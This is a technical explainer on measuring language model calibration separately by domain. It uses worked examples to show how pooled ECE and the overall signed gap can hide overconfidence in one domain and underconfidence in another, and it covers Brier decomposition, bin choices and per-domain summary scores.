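# Measuring language model calibration by domain: how pooled scores hide opposite errors

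## Confidence, calibration and the usual overall score

Calibration is how closely a language model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are correct. Each answer is either right or wrong, so calibration can only be measured over many answers. For example, an assistant might answer many questions about who directed a film and many about the maximum daily dose of a drug, all with 80% confidence. If 70% of the film answers and 90% of the dosage answers are correct, the assistant is overconfident about films and underconfident about dosages. An evaluator who pools equal numbers of both will find that 80% are correct and measure no calibration error.

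Whether assistants err in this way is an open question. One hypothesis is that they are overconfident in casual talk because users approve of confidence, and overcautious in medicine, law and finance because of fear of liability. Testing both the pattern and this explanation requires a confidence value and a mark of right or wrong for every answer.

### Where a confidence value comes from

Researchers estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, its stated confidence, or the agreement among its repeated answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses the same three categories.

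A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question an evaluator can read off the probability of the letter the model picked. For a longer answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in turn:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

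Each token probability is at most one, so long answers get small products, and evaluators often take the $T$-th root to compensate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only kind of confidence a model produces without being asked. But users never see it, and many commercial services do not return it. It is also less informative after written reasoning, because if the model has already written that the answer must be C, the probability of the final letter C mostly reflects that sentence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they tried to compare token probabilities with stated confidence.

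Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works with any model, but the values are coarse. When Michael and colleagues asked eleven models about life expectancy, the ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, and the reasoning models (which write out a chain of thought before answering) did so in 61.1%. The values also cluster near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small open models on a mathematics training set. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below one half, and the clustering was the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

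Phrases such as "probably" have to be converted into numbers before their calibration can be measured, and people disagree about which numbers to use. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), speakers and listeners use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human values for 115 phrases from psychology and decision science and applied them to model output. In most of their tests the values gave some information about whether an answer was right, but with GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems they separated right from wrong answers worse than chance. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) instead gives each phrase the accuracy of the answers that contain it. Each phrase then matches accuracy by construction on the data that supplied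 the values, so an overconfident "certainly" can be detected only on other data.

An evaluator can estimate a model's confidence from how often its answers agree, without asking the model to report it. The evaluator asks the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence in that answer. If 40 of 50 replies name the same director, confidence is 80%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to decide which replies mean the same thing. Picking the most common answer and measuring its share on the same replies would overstate the share, because chance helped that answer become the most common. The paper therefore uses half of the replies to pick the answer and the other half to measure its share. The result still measures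 only agreement, and a model can give the same wrong answer all 50 times.

### Marking the answers

An answer key can mark multiple-choice questions, tests can mark code, and a program can check many mathematical results. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) recommends such tasks because the mark does not depend on settings that someone has to choose. But most of what people ask an assistant is open-ended, and the marks for open-ended answers are estimates.

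The crudest method marks a reply correct only if it exactly matches an answer on a reference list. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a human check of 141 replies to trivia-style questions. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 replies that the annotators judged correct and accepted none of the 26 they judged wrong. Accuracy was therefore 82% by human marking and 48% by exact match. A model with a mean confidence of 82% on those questions would have looked overconfident by 34 percentage points purely because of the exact-match marking.

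Scores for word overlap are more lenient, but Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that one widely used score, ROUGE-L, favours short replies. Token probabilities also fall as replies get longer. A long correct reply then gets low confidence and is marked wrong, so the confidence value appears to have predicted an error that never happened. Across 450 replies with four human annotators each, language models acting as judges agreed with people best, and Santilli and colleagues recommend them where possible. A judge that sees only the reference list can still be misled when correct answers are missing from it. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 replies that were wrong according to the references but correct according to their annotators. Judges with the references alone gave these replies mean scores of about 0.3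 out of 1, while judges that also had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Ielanskyi and colleagues average over several judges because a verdict can change with the prompt, the choice of judge, or a second run of the same judge.

Judge errors are a particular danger when comparing domains, because a judge with the same error rates everywhere can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident in one domain and underconfident in another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If true accuracy is 90% in an easy domain and 50% in a hard one, this judge reports 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% in the easy domain and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% in the hard one. A perfectly calibrated model would then look overconfident by 6 points in the easy domain and underconfident by 10 in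 the hard one. Evaluators can correct for this by estimating the two error rates on answers that people have marked. In this example, they would subtract 0.30 from the reported accuracy and divide by 0.60. The human-marked sample should cover each domain, since a judge may well be worse at marking answers about dosages than answers about films.

### The signed gap, the reliability diagram and ECE

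A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$, a fraction $c$ of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. The simplest summary of miscalibration is the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. Michael and colleagues measured a mean stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% over all their question sets, a signed gap of +9 points.

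A reliability diagram shows more detail than an overall score. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins that fall below the diagonal and underconfident in bins above it.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With $N$ answers in all and $n_b$ of them in bin $b$,

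$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the accuracy in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ its mean confidence. Take 100 invented answers in three bins:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 12 | 60% | −10 points |
| 60–80% | 30 | 75% | 21 | 70% | +5 points |
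| 80–100% | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | +15 points |

ECE is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.11. The signed gap over all 100 answers is smaller, at +7 points (80% mean confidence minus 73% accuracy), because the underconfident bottom bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the higher bins. In ECE the bottom bin adds to the total, because ECE drops the sign of each bin's gap before adding. Errors can still offset each other within a bin, where ECE averages first, as with film and dosage answers given at the same 80% confidence.

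An ECE also depends on how confidence is measured, and the choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested commercial models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.52 with stated confidence and 0.18 with agreement between repeated answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.20 with stated confidence and 0.35 with agreement. Claude gave highly consistent answers but was right on only 48% of the questions, so its agreement was far higher than its accuracy. A claim that one of the two is better calibrated therefore has to specify the measure of confidence. Stated confidence is presumably closer to what users experience, since they rarely ask the same question fifty times.

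Public reports on language models rarely include even this overall score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration figures. They call their review an illustration, not a full survey.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

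$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A correct answer at 80% confidence scores 0.04 and a wrong one scores 0.64. If the true chance of being correct is $p$, the expected score for reporting $c$ is $p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$. For $p = 0.8$, reporting 80% scores 0.16 on average and reporting 95% scores 0.1825. Reporting the true chance gives the best expected score, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. The Brier score combines two components, which *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) lists as calibration and refinement. The term $(c-p)^2$ measures miscalibration. The term $p(1-p)$ remains even when the confidence matches the true chance, and it is largest for questions the model gets right half the time, so a poor Brier score may only mean that the questions were hard.

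The Brier score is as sensitive to how answers are marked as the other measures here. Feng and colleagues used exact-match marking to choose among several ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence. The chosen adjustments scored 0.239 Brier points better than the raw confidence under exact-match marking, but 0.103 points worse when humans marked the same 141 answers. When exact matching rejects a correct answer, the score favours whichever method gave that answer lower confidence. This effect follows from the score's formula, but the usual size of the reversal is uncertain, because on a new set of questions it shrank to 0.017, which is within sampling error.

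### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is better calibrated than one that is right 95% of the time and reports 75%. In the life-expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues, a model guesses the age at death of a person of a given sex who has already reached a given age, then states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years of the truth. Official life tables supply the true probability. Two older models were almost equally accurate, but their calibration differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 53.8%, a mean confidence of 53.4% and an ECE of 0.025, while Claude Haiku 3 had an accuracy of 53.0%, a mean confidence of 79.8% and an ECE of 0.267.

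Calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you win, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Halving every confidence value ruins calibration but doesn't change AUROC, because the order stays the same. Conversely, an assistant that is right on 73% of all questions and reports 73% confidence every time has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence can't help a user decide which answers to check.

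Training can reduce a model's calibration error without making its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that penalises the squared difference between confidence and outcome. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly switched from one frequently used confidence value to another. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

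A model can do well on both measures even if its confidence doesn't depend on the answer it gives. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a simulation in which confidence reflects only how hard each question is. This confidence score had a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83 because easy questions get more right answers. Knowing how hard a question is is somewhat useful, but this kind of confidence cannot distinguish a right dose from a wrong one in two replies to the same question.

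All of these scores describe a model together with a particular set of questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) proves that a confidence measure with perfect calibration on a benchmark can be badly miscalibrated on parts of it. The proof uses the subset of wrong answers, where any confidence above zero is too high. This criticism is a little unfair, since nobody can pick out the wrong answers in advance. Users do, however, know a question's domain before they ask it, such as whether it is about a film or a drug.

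## How opposite errors cancel in a pooled score

Computing ECE requires only the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was correct. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) points out that the definition of calibration depends on nothing else. Because the pooled score does not depend on the domain of each question, overconfidence about films can offset underconfidence about drug doses.

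### One bin, several domains

Consider a single confidence bin $b$ with $n_b$ answers, of which $n_{db}$ come from domain $d$. Write $g_{db}$ for the signed gap of those $n_{db}$ answers. The signed gap of the whole bin is the average of the domain gaps, weighted by the number of answers from each domain:

$$g_b = \sum_d \frac{n_{db}}{n_b}\, g_{db}$$

To get pooled ECE, the evaluator averages over domains and then drops the sign. To get within-domain ECE, the evaluator drops the sign of every $g_{db}$ and then averages. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. With $N$ answers in all and $n_d$ in domain $d$, this gives

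$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|g_b| \;=\; \sum_b \Bigl|\sum_d \frac{n_{db}}{N}\, g_{db}\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_b \sum_d \frac{n_{db}}{N}\,|g_{db}| \;=\; \sum_d \frac{n_d}{N}\,\mathrm{ECE}_d$$

Pooled ECE is never larger than within-domain ECE, and the two are equal only if no bin contains both an overconfident domain and an underconfident one. A bin that contains both adds less to pooled ECE than to within-domain ECE, and the difference is twice the smaller contribution. If casual answers in a bin contribute 0.05 of overconfidence and medical answers contribute 0.02 of underconfidence, the bin adds 0.07 to within-domain ECE but only 0.03 to pooled ECE. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) proves the same inequality for groups of inputs that differ in how closely they resemble the rest of the data, and calls the reduction a cancellation effect.

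The proof requires the pool and the domains to use the same bin edges. Some evaluators choose edges so that every bin holds the same number of answers, which makes the edges differ between domains. In an extreme case, an evaluator might use ten bins for the pool but only one for each domain. Overconfidence at 90% and underconfidence at 60% would then offset each other within a domain's single bin, and the pooled error could be larger than the domain errors.

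Macro-ECE has no such guarantee, because it gives every domain the same weight. Suppose a model is overconfident by 10 points on 900 casual answers and calibrated on 100 medical ones. Its pooled ECE is 0.09 and its macro-ECE is 0.05. Equal weighting can also raise macro-ECE. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) report a pooled ECE of 0.073 and a macro-ECE of 0.143 over question types. Cancellation may not explain the whole difference, because macro-ECE gives a type with 25 questions the same weight as one with 681.

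A within-domain ECE above the pooled ECE is not enough to show that the domains differ, because the inequality also holds for meaningless groups. If answers were split into two "domains" by coin toss, within-domain ECE would usually be slightly higher than pooled ECE, because chance moves the gaps of the two halves in different directions. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes the related drawback that finer groups leave fewer answers per bin, which makes the estimates more variable.

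If a model is calibrated in every domain, every $g_{db}$ is zero, so pooled ECE is also zero. But a pooled ECE of zero does not imply that the model is calibrated in every domain, because opposite errors can cancel. If pooled ECE is 0.10, at least one domain has an ECE of 0.10 or more, since pooled ECE is at most the weighted average of the domain ECEs, and that average cannot exceed the largest of them. A low pooled ECE does not rule out a high ECE in any domain.

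### Equal confidence, unequal accuracy

Suppose a model answers 500 casual and 500 medical questions and gives every answer a confidence of 80%. It gets 350 of the casual answers right (70%) and 450 of the medical ones (90%). All 1,000 answers fall into one bin, and 800 (80%) are right, so pooled ECE is 0. Yet the model is overconfident by 10 points on casual questions and underconfident by 10 points on medical ones, so its ECE within each domain is 0.10.

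The stated 80% is accurate for someone who draws questions at random from both halves, but few people use an assistant that way. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument with a very similar example, in which a model gives 80% confidence to two groups of answers with accuracies of 65% and 95%. It also describes two users who ask two questions each and receive every answer at 80% confidence. One asks about countries and gets two wrong answers, a calibration error of 0.8, while the other asks about politics and gets two right answers, an error of 0.2. The paper gives the model's average calibration error as 0.5, the mean of the two users' errors. Pooled ECE, by the paper's own definition, would be only 0.3, because two of the four answers are right.

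The hidden error matters once someone acts on the model's confidence. If a clinic has a pharmacist check every answer below 85%, the pharmacist will check all 500 medical answers, although 450 of them are correct. Someone who accepts any answer at 80% or above will accept all the casual answers, and 30% of those will be wrong.

How much error can cancel depends on the confidence level. If answers given at confidence $c$ have a pooled gap of zero, their average domain gap can be at most $2c(1-c)$, which is 0.32 at 80% confidence but only 0.095 at 95%. It reaches this maximum when a share $c$ of the answers comes from domains where the model is always right and the rest from domains where it is always wrong. Answers given at 95% can be underconfident by at most 5 points, which leaves little to offset overconfidence, and answers given at 100% cannot be underconfident at all.

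Opposite errors can also cancel when a model uses many different confidence values. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) generated 10,000 artificial data points in three clusters, with confidence varying across the points. In one cluster, the true log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, matched the confidence. In the other two, they were one unit higher and one unit lower. At 80% confidence, this makes the true rates 80%, 92% and 60%. If the clusters are equally common at that confidence, the pooled accuracy is 77%, only 3 points below the confidence, even though one cluster is overconfident by 20 points and another underconfident by 12. The pooled reliability diagram in their experiment lay close to the diagonal, while the diagrams for the separate clusters showed large errors.

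### Unequal confidence, equal accuracy

Now suppose the model gives its 500 casual answers 90% confidence and its 500 medical answers 70%, and that 80% of each set are right. The domain gaps are again +10 and −10 points. Mean confidence and accuracy over all 1,000 answers are both 80%, so the overall signed gap is 0. But the casual and medical answers fall into different confidence bins, so their gaps don't cancel in pooled ECE, which is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, the same as within-domain ECE.

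Opposite domain errors cancel in ECE only where the domains share a confidence level, but they cancel in the overall signed gap whatever the confidence levels are. Statisticians call a zero overall gap calibration-in-the-large, and *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) warns that a model can satisfy it and still be miscalibrated within subgroups. A zero gap is also easy to achieve. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) point out in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* that correcting the overall level of a model's probabilities can produce one without making the model calibrated.

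Wide bins let opposite errors cancel in ECE again. If a single bin covered 50% to 100%, the 90% and 70% answers would both fall in it and ECE would be 0. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that merging different confidence values into one bin can lower ECE but never raise it. In its example, confidence is 25% or 75% with equal probability and the outcome is a fair coin toss. The true ECE is 0.25, but putting every prediction in one bin gives 0.

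ECE can also be split by direction, as *V-ECE* (2026) does, into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. For the model that gives 90% and 70%, each part is 0.05, so an evaluator can tell that the model is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others, but not in which domains. For the model that gives 80% everywhere, both parts are 0, because the method averages accuracy over all answers at the same confidence before comparing the two.

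Computing one signed gap per domain reveals the errors in both of these examples, but it can miss others. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared ECE with the average size of the signed gap across groups. They proved that a classifier choosing among four labels can have an ECE of 0 and an average group gap of 0.375. They also proved that the group gaps can all be 0 while ECE is 0.375, with low-confidence answers underconfident and high-confidence answers overconfident inside each group. If a model errs in the same direction at every confidence level and in every group, the two measures agree. Within-domain ECE separates answers by domain and by confidence, so it detects both kinds of error as long as the bins are narrow.

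### Which pattern the hypothesis predicts

The satisfaction-and-liability hypothesis holds that user approval pushes confidence up in casual talk and fear of liability pushes it down in medicine. If the model is about equally accurate in both, this produces the pattern with 90% and 70% confidence. The errors would cancel only in the overall signed gap. Pooled ECE would detect them, and the reliability diagram would fall below the diagonal at high confidence and rise above it at lower confidence.

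The errors would vanish from pooled ECE only if the two pressures brought confidence to the same level in both domains. If the model is overconfident by 10 points on casual questions and underconfident by 10 points on medical ones, it would have to be 20 points more accurate on the medical questions. The hypothesis does not imply such a difference in accuracy.

Models may still often state the same confidence levels in different domains, because they use so few distinct values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and popular misconceptions. Each model's three most common values covered between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. These figures are averages over the three question sets,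 so they don't show whether a model's most common values change with the domain.

If a model's stated confidence barely changes between domains, the domains share a bin, and any difference in accuracy between them becomes a difference in signed gap. Stating the same confidence everywhere would then be enough to produce the opposite errors, without any influence from user approval or liability. A model that is equally accurate in two domains but states higher confidence in the casual one would be better evidence for the hypothesis, though it still wouldn't show what caused the shift.

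A model that often gives the same number near the top of the scale also has less room for the underconfidence that the hypothesis predicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68.4% of its replies to Dai and Wang and was right in 79% of those cases. Because 100 is the top of the scale, it could not have been underconfident on those replies in any domain, so any overconfidence in them cannot cancel.

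### Changing the mix of questions

The pooled ECE of 0 in the equal-confidence example depends on having as many medical questions as casual ones. If the same model, still 80% confident, answers 800 casual questions and 200 medical ones, it gets 560 + 180 = 740 right. Its accuracy is then 74%, and pooled ECE rises to 0.06. With 200 casual and 800 medical questions, accuracy is 86% and pooled ECE is again 0.06, but the model now looks underconfident. If casual questions make up a share $w$ of the total, confidence minus accuracy is $0.2w - 0.1$. Pooled ECE is the absolute value of this gap, so changing only the mix of questions can move it anywhere from 0 to 0.10.

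| Confidence (casual / medical) | Share of casual questions | Overall signed gap | Pooled ECE | Within-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 80% / 80% | 80% | +6 points | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 80% / 80% | 20% | −6 points | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 90% / 70% | 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% / 70% | 80% | +6 points | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Within-domain ECE stays at 0.10 in this table only because both domains have an ECE of 0.10. If their ECEs differed, the weighted average would also change with the mix of domains, but each domain's own ECE would not change as long as its questions stayed the same.

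This is why Matta and colleagues treat calibration as a property of a confidence measure together with a distribution of questions. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) write that distribution as a weighted mixture of domains, $p(x) = \sum_d \alpha_d\, p_d(x)$, where $\alpha_d$ is the share of questions from domain $d$. They observe that people rarely ask questions from the whole mixture at once. They also report that LLaMA-65B, an older open model, had a lower ECE on a 57-subject benchmark as a whole than on most of the individual subjects.

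Each domain's share of a benchmark usually reflects how many questions the benchmark's makers could collect, and may not match what people ask an assistant. Two evaluators using different shares can correctly report different pooled ECEs for the same model. To apply a published score to their own questions, readers need the benchmark's mix of domains or, better, the results for each domain.

### A constant confidence

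The model that gives 80% everywhere is calibrated on the pool because its one confidence value equals its average accuracy. The same is true of the assistant that is right 73% of the time and always reports 73%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a constant of this kind to show that perfect calibration can fail to reflect the true probability for each case. Matta and colleagues use such a constant to argue that calibration is too weak a standard on its own.

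If a model gives every answer the same confidence and is calibrated overall, it makes opposite errors whenever its accuracy differs between domains. The differences between its confidence and its accuracy in each domain, weighted by the number of answers, must add up to zero, so if some are positive, others are negative. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) compares questions about US state capitals with requests for citations to theorems in functional analysis, where one would expect very different accuracy. The same confidence could be calibrated for the two kinds of question together while being far too low for the capitals and far too high for the citations.

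The constant confidence needed for calibration also changes with the mix of questions. In the example with 800 casual and 200 medical questions, it is 74%, even though the model's accuracy in each domain is unchanged. Setting the model's confidence to 74% on those questions would make it less calibrated on the medical ones, where the gap would grow from −10 to −16 points.

### Why the Brier score doesn't cancel

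The Brier score squares the difference between confidence and outcome for each answer before averaging. The pooled score is therefore exactly the average of the domain scores, weighted by the number of answers, and overconfidence in one domain cannot offset underconfidence in another. But the score also includes the term $p(1-p)$, which reflects how hard the questions are.

When the model gives 80% confidence everywhere, its casual answers, 70% of which are correct, have a Brier score of 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.10² = 0.22. Its medical answers, 90% of which are correct, score 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10² = 0.10. With equal numbers of each, the pooled score is 0.16. A model that gave 80% everywhere and was right 80% of the time in both domains would also score 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so a model with two 10-point errors and a model with none get the same pooled score.

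Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a formula that separates the parts. Let $c$ be the confidence, $a$ the accuracy of all answers given at that confidence, and $p$ the chance of a correct answer given what the evaluator knows about the question. With a bar for the average over all answers, the expected Brier score is

$$\mathrm{BS} = \overline{(c-a)^2} + \overline{(a-p)^2} + \overline{p(1-p)}$$

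The term with $c-a$ measures miscalibration on the pool. The term with $a-p$ is the grouping loss, which measures how much the chance of being right varies among answers with the same confidence. The remaining uncertainty is the difficulty term again. If the evaluator knows only the domain of each question, the examples with equal numbers of casual and medical questions split as follows:

| Confidence (casual / medical) | Accuracy (casual / medical) | Miscalibration | Grouping loss | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
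|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 80% / 80% | 70% / 90% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 90% / 70% | 80% / 80% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Cancelled errors still add to the Brier score as grouping loss, but an evaluator here needs the accuracy in each domain to calculate that loss, and anyone who has it can compute the domain gaps directly. Difficulty also affects the score much more than these errors do. A 10-point gap adds only 0.01 to a domain's score, whereas lowering accuracy from 90% to 70% adds 0.12. Changing the mix to 80% casual questions raises the pooled score from 0.16 to 0.196, and changing it to 20% lowers it to 0.124. Separate Brier scores for the domains can mislead for the same reason. Someone who saw 0.22 for casual questions and 0.10 for medical ones might conclude that the model's confidence was much less reliable on casual questions,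 although it is off by 10 points in both.

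## Reliability diagrams and summary scores for each domain

To detect opposite errors, an evaluator chooses the domains, assigns each question to one, and then draws a reliability diagram and computes a signed gap for each domain. The evaluator computes summary scores last because each one omits information that the diagrams and gaps contain.

### Choosing the domains

The evaluator should write down the domains, the rule for assigning questions to them and the edges of the confidence bins before looking at any results. Someone who chooses domains afterwards can merge and split them until the gaps look large or small. Among many possible splits, a few will also show opposite gaps by chance.

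The domain should also depend only on the question, because grouping by the correct answer can give extreme errors that users can't act on. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models that judge whether a text is harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags too many texts, had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on benign ones. Those figures show a developer which mistake the model tends to make. But a moderator doesn't know in advance which texts are benign, so can't use either figure to decide how far to trust a particular flag.

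### Labelling the questions

The easiest way to label questions by domain is to use the dataset each one comes from. *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026) divides a Chinese benchmark of 307,900 questions into general, medical, legal and financial domains this way. But datasets differ in more than their subject. The medical questions in this benchmark include professional examinations, while the general ones include reading comprehension and a product catalogue. A difference in calibration between the two domains could therefore come from the type of task.

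Real conversations have no domain labels, so researchers usually ask another language model to assign them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) and *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) both gave the labelling model only the user's messages, because they were studying what users ask for. This precaution also matters for calibration. If the labelling model saw the assistant's replies, a question's domain could depend on how the assistant answered it. For example, a casual question about tiredness might be labelled medical because the assistant recommended a doctor.

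People can also label the questions or check a sample of the labels, but they often disagree. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), two people sorted 100 prompts into seven broad topics without seeing a language model's labels. They agreed on 76% of the prompts, and the model agreed with each of them on 67%. With 25 narrower topics, the two people agreed on 73%, and the model agreed with them on 58% and 60%. Mohseni and Spanakis report a much better result for legal topics, where two reviewers accepted the model's label in 94% of their judgments. But these reviewers saw the label before deciding whether it was right, and Mohseni and Spanakis acknowledge that this may have influenced the reviewers' decisions. Labelling without seeing the model's choice takes longer but is a fairer test.

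### One diagram and one gap per domain

Every domain's reliability diagram should use the same bin edges, such as ten bins of equual width. Language models often state round numbers, so the evaluator also has to decide which bin includes a confidence that falls exactly on an edge. Khan and Misri's code puts 80% in the bin from 70% to 80%. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* recommends plotting each bin at its mean confidence instead of at its centre. If every answer in the 70% to 80% bin has 80% confidence and 80% of them are right, plotting the point at the centre, 75%, would make a calibrated model look underconfident by 5 points. Each diagram should also show how many answers are in each bin, since the point for a bin with few answers can lie far from the diagonal by chance.

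The evaluator then computes each domain's signed gap. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also counts overconfidence as positive, but the "expected signed calibration error" in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) subtracts confidence from accuracy, so a positive value there means underconfidence.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, all with 80% confidence:

| Domain | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Signed gap | Share of answers × gap |
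|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 600 | 444 | 74% | +6 points | +3.6 points |
| Medical | 200 | 176 | 88% | −8 points | −1.6 points |
| Legal | 100 | 92 | 92% | −12 points | −1.2 points |
| Financial | 100 | 88 | 88% | −8 points | −0.8 points |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The pooled reliability diagram has a single point, exactly on the diagonal, so pooled ECE is 0. Each domain's diagram also has a single point, which lies below the diagonal for the casual domain and above it for the other three. The last column shows how much each domain adds to the overall signed gap, and its entries sum to zero. Khan and Misri draw these contributions as a bar chart for Laya, a small model that assigns probabilities to a given list of options. Laya's overall gap was +2.7 points, but one group of questions contributed +5.7 points and others offset more than half of that.

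### The summary scores

Three scores summarise the domain ECEs. Within-domain ECE, as before, weights them by the number of answers. With $D$ domains, the other two are:

$$\text{macro-ECE} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \mathrm{ECE}_d \qquad \text{worst-domain ECE} = \max_d\, \mathrm{ECE}_d$$

Each domain in the table has only one confidence value, so its ECE is the size of its signed gap. Within-domain ECE is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.072. Macro-ECE is (0.06 + 0.08 + 0.12 + 0.08) / 4 = 0.085, and worst-domain ECE is 0.12, from the legal questions. The difference between within-domain and pooled ECE, also 0.072, measures how much error cancelled out when the domains were pooled.

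Within-domain ECE can hide a serious error in a small domain. The legal questions have the largest error in the table but add only 0.012 to the score. If a benchmark has few legal questions, a low within-domain ECE doesn't show that the model is well calibrated on them.

Macro-ECE gives every domain the same weight, however rarely people ask about it, so the score depends on how the evaluator divides the domains. If the evaluator merged the legal and financial questions, the combined domain would contain 200 answers, 90% correct, with a gap of −10 points. Macro-ECE would fall from 0.085 to 0.080 and worst-domain ECE from 0.12 to 0.10, with no change in the model's answers. Within-domain ECE would still be 0.072, because the model errs in the same direction at the same confidence in both domains.

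Worst-domain ECE gives no information about the other domains. In the table, the medical and financial errors could both grow from 8 to 12 points without changing it. The worst domain is also often a small one, where chance errors are largest. *Safety-Flag* uses pooled ECE as its main measure because small groups of answers tend to give ECE values that are too high. This bias is a good reason to be careful with the domain scores, but opposite errors cancel again in the pooled score.

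The difference between within-domain and pooled ECE shows only errors that cancel when domains are pooled. It is zero for a model that is overconfident by 20 points in every domain, so it is useful only alongside the pooled ECE.

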